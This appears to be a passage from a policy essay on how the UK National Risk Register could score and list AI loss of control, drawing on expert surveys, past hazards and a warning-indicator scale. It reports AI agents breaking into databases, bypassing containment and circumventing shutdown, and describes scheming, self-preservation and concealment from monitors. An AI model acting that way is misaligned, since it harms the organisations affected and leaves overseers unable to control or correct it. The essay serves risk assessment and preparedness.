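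In the 2026 matrix, which the UK government reproduces in its guide, an impact score of 4 and a likelihood of 10% would put the example in the same box as severe space weather, digital resilience failure and outbreaks of emerging disease. In the third likelihood band, it would be next to flooding and heatwaves. At 0.1%, it would be in a box that now contains only one risk, where it might never get a specific plan.

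The event in the example is an accident, so it belongs among the non-malicious risks. If somebody deliberately released an agent to cause harm and then lost control of it, the malicious category would fit better. The register already lists accidental failures of the water supply separately from cyber attacks on it, and could list the two kinds of AI event separately too.

If the danger is growing, it would be a mistake to use the two-year period for both, even though officials chose that period for threats that change quickly. If the yearly chance doubled every year and came to 10% over five years, the first two years would account for only about 1%. Scoring the risk over five years and updating it often would give planners more warning.

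### What 64 experts told an Australian charity

The Australian charity Good Ancestors has already scored five AI threats with a version of the UK method. In 2025 it asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm could be, and whether the government's existing measures were adequate. *Horizon 2* (2025), its submission to an Australian government consultation, reports the results.

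| Threat | Experts who thought moderate harm at least 55% likely | Experts who expected "significant" harm or worse if it happened | Experts who called government measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents, which make errors or invent results | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Misuse of models that anyone can download | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 33% | 77% | 84% |
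| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

For loss of control, 54% of the experts chose "catastrophic", meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in damage. They put its likelihood at 10–20%. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) concluded that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequences.

That comparison is misleading because it combines the likelihood of a fairly small event with the severity of a large one. The 10–20% is the chance of at least moderate harm, which in the Australian study starts at nine deaths or A$20 million. The UK calls nine deaths "limited" and gives them a score of 2, and its assessors estimate the chance of the worst-case scenario itself. If one loss-of-control event in ten were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1–2%, one likelihood band below a pandemic. The survey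 does not show the true fraction.

It is also unclear whether the experts were scoring one event or a yearly total, because the researchers describe some of the harm as annual while the UK method scores a single emergency. The choice of experts may also have affected the scores. Good Ancestors campaigns on AI policy, and Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) used the survey to argue for an Australian AI Act. Contributors quoted in that press release include the head of AI safety at one organisation and an AI governance researcher, and people in such jobs may worry about AI more than other specialists do.

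The categories also overlap. Good Ancestors' example of an unauthorised action is an agent that breaks into confidential databases while doing market research, which is close to what happened in 2026. But some of the models also bypassed containment, which Good Ancestors includes in its definition of loss of control. A UK assessor would need to consider both rows of the table.

The order of the threats is more reliable than the percentages. Fewer experts expected harm from loss of control than from any other threat, but more of them thought it would be catastrophic, and more thought the government was unprepared.

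A newer and larger survey also leaves the likelihood uncertain. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants usually see the group's answers and can revise their own. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that the experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years without further action. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

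If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be over 85%. The experts may have seen the risks as different descriptions of the same few disasters, or their estimates may have been too high. With practical safeguards, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. A department using such an estimate in the register would therefore have to state which safeguards it was assuming.

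### Ways into the register

The earlier cases suggest five ways in which AI loss of control could get an entry.

| Way in | Precedent | Approximate delay | Situation for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Volcanic ash, 2010 to 2012; IT outage, 2024 to 2026 | Two years | Several near misses in 2026, but no national emergency |
| Review after a different crisis | Severe space weather, after the ash cloud | Two years | A future cyber attack or IT failure could prompt one |
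| Senior insider's request | Antimicrobial resistance, 2013 to 2015 | Two years for a description, almost eight for a place on the matrix | The head of MI5 has warned about the risk in public |
| Statutory mandate | The US Act of 2022, followed by RAND's assessment in 2024 | Up to two years | The UK has no equivalent law |
| Promotion from the chronic list | None among the hazards covered here | Unknown | AI is already on the chronic list |

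A triggering event is the most familiar route into a risk register, but it is the worst one to wait for. The older method did not require one. New research, a change in the country's vulnerability, or lessons from emergencies and exercises, including those abroad, could also justify an entry. The 2026 break-ins could serve as evidence on several of these grounds.

An exercise would be an inexpensive way to produce more evidence. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes two discussion exercises it ran that included elements of a loss-of-control incident. They exposed a gap in participants' understanding of the consequences. A UK department could run one with hospitals and cloud companies to find out whether existing plans for cyber attacks would work in such an incident, which is also the main question in deciding whether AI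 loss of control needs a separate entry.

A request from a senior official is probably the quickest route onto the register that does not depend on a disaster. Under the older method, a department proposed a new risk with a written rationale that cited its evidence. The science department already has loss-of-control scenarios in its own register, so its chief scientific adviser could ask the Cabinet Office for a decision, much as Dame Sally Davies did for antimicrobial resistance. Her experience shows why the request should include a scenario that officials can score.

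Legislation would take longer but could force the government to consider the hazard. The Cabinet Office has asked for views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which gives campaigners a chance to propose a duty like the American one. But such a duty would not guarantee a response plan. PolicyRisk, a reference site, describes the US law as more about assessment than operations.

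Promoting AI from the chronic list would be difficult because there is no obvious way to turn a broad trend into an emergency. Under the older method, officials wrote the worst case for a chronic risk as an increase over a set period. A rise in AI misbehaviour over five years would give a hospital nothing definite to prepare for. It would be more useful to keep AI on the chronic list and add a separate acute event, as the government could also do for a resistant infection.

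### Why 2028 is a weak forecast

Volcanic ash, antimicrobial resistance and the IT outage each took about two years to reach the public register. The same delay after the incidents of summer 2026 would mean an entry for AI loss of control in 2028.

The main problem with this forecast is that two of those cases followed a real emergency, whereas the AI incidents were near misses. The 1982 near miss with volcanic ash did not lead to an entry for 30 years. The starting date for antimicrobial resistance is also debatable, since the delay is 17 years if counted from the Lords report of 1998 instead of Davies's request.

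The two-year pattern may also reflect the publication timetable more than the time officials needed to assess the risk. The government published ten editions between 2008 and 2026, an average of one every two years. The January 2025 edition came out six months after the IT outage, so an entry that missed that edition could not appear until July 2026, even if officials finished the assessment much earlier.

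All three hazards also eventually got an entry. Hazards that someone proposed but officials never listed have no delay to measure, so the average leaves out the worst outcomes. Even if AI loss of control were certain to get an entry and resembled the other cases, with only three examples there would be about a one in four chance that its delay would be longer than all of theirs.

An entry could also come sooner, because officials now update risks continuously. A serious AI emergency would probably speed it up further. So 2028 is plausible, but these cases give little reason to prefer it to 2027 or 2031, or to assume there will be an entry at all.

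### Where the older hazards are poor guides

Old measurements of the Sun remain useful because it behaves much as it did in 1859, but AI systems change within a single planning cycle, so measurements of them can soon be out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) reports that new AI capabilities abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. More than 100 people from AI developers, governments, universities and civil society contributed to the document.

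The contributors also estimate that the best downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones. The last two editions of the UK register were 18 months apart, so a capability that only one company has when officials write a scenario could be available to anyone by the time they publish it. This matters for the invented example because a supplier can at least try to switch off agents on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

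Officials also find it harder to get evidence on AI loss of control than on solar storms, because AI developers hold most of it. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 people from different areas of national security. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they said the US government cannot verify leading developers' claims about their products. Developers' own staff may have a similar difficulty. Casper and Mindermann point out that companies increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which makes the oversight harder for people to check.

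The main difference between AI loss of control and volcanic eruptions is that specialists disagree about whether the AI hazard exists. Volcanologists argued about the size and timing of eruptions, not about whether they could happen. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist", although it had found examples of every warning behaviour on its list. These findings are compatible because a model can deceive its operators without being able to stop them from switching it off. The break-ins later that year did not settle the question, because people could still stop the models.

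### Where the comparison helps

As with Disease X, officials could plan for AI loss of control without knowing its exact cause, by specifying how long the AI agents operate and which services fail. Disease X is a less helpful precedent for estimating likelihood, because several pandemics in the past century give officials some idea of how often a new one arrives, but there is no such record for AI loss of control.

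Severe space weather is a better precedent for building a scenario from a mechanism. The scientists' scenario was far more severe than any storm measured in Britain, but they could explain how a larger storm would cause damage. Most steps in the AI example have also happened, separately and on a smaller scale.

The failure to shut the agents down is the least well supported step in the scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology cites evidence that AI systems can circumvent shutdown mechanisms to finish a task, but that is far less than resisting a determined company for ten days. An expert panel could therefore concentrate on this step and ask suppliers to demonstrate that they can stop their agents across many customers at once. A successful demonstration would sharply reduce the estimated likelihood, while a failed one would make the case for an entry much stronger.

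An AI entry could give a source for each number and mark where numbers are missing, as the space weather scenarios do. Every estimate would also need a date, so that readers know which generation of models it describes.

### Using warning signs instead of a frequency

When officials cannot count past emergencies, they can watch for behaviour that might precede one. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It distinguishes an indicator, a type of behaviour that could signal danger, from an indication, a documented case of that behaviour.

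The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. The number and seriousness of the indications determine the warning level.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
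| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Failure of control, with large-scale harm and few ways to contain it |

The incidents of 2026 are hard to place on this scale. Most of the break-ins began in tests, which suggests level 1, but they affected real organisations. The unintended actions during Anthropic's internal use fit level 2, and similar incidents at several developers could justify level 3. An assessor would have to decide whether a test with an accidental internet connection counts as real use.

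The levels would be most useful to the register as triggers for action. For example, the Cabinet Office could commit in advance to reassessing the risk when level 3 is reached, and to holding an exercise within six months. Officials would then not have to argue about how important each incident was while it was still in the news.

The levels do not give a probability, though, and the method depends on people noticing the behaviour. Casper and Mindermann's document describes attempts by AI systems to undermine control as both an early warning of losing control and a major obstacle to testing. A system that hides its behaviour well could keep the warning level low.

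### Preparing without a probability

Another approach is to prepare first and worry less about the exact likelihood. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) summarises a guide that three researchers developed with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to adapt as knowledge improves. It addresses the choice governments face between acting on limited evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late.

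In the invented example, hospitals could reduce their vulnerability by practising working without their usual software. Organisations could limit the spread by giving agents access only to the systems they need for a task, as Stix and colleagues also recommend. Hospitals could keep their ability to adapt by avoiding contracts that tie them to a single supplier. These measures make sense whether the five-year chance is 0.1% or 10%, and they would also help during a cyber attack or an ordinary outage.

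Officials can measure some of this vulnerability directly. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. A UK assessor could also count how many hospitals, water companies and banks allow AI agents to change their systems without a person's approval. That number would be far more reliable than any current estimate of how often agents will escape control.

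The approach offers little protection against the takeover scenario, where prevention is what matters. It also doesn't show how much a minister should spend on AI instead of floods, and even measures that help with many emergencies have to compete for money. An entry, even one with a very uncertain score, could support a department's bids in a spending review, as the entry for space weather did in 2025.
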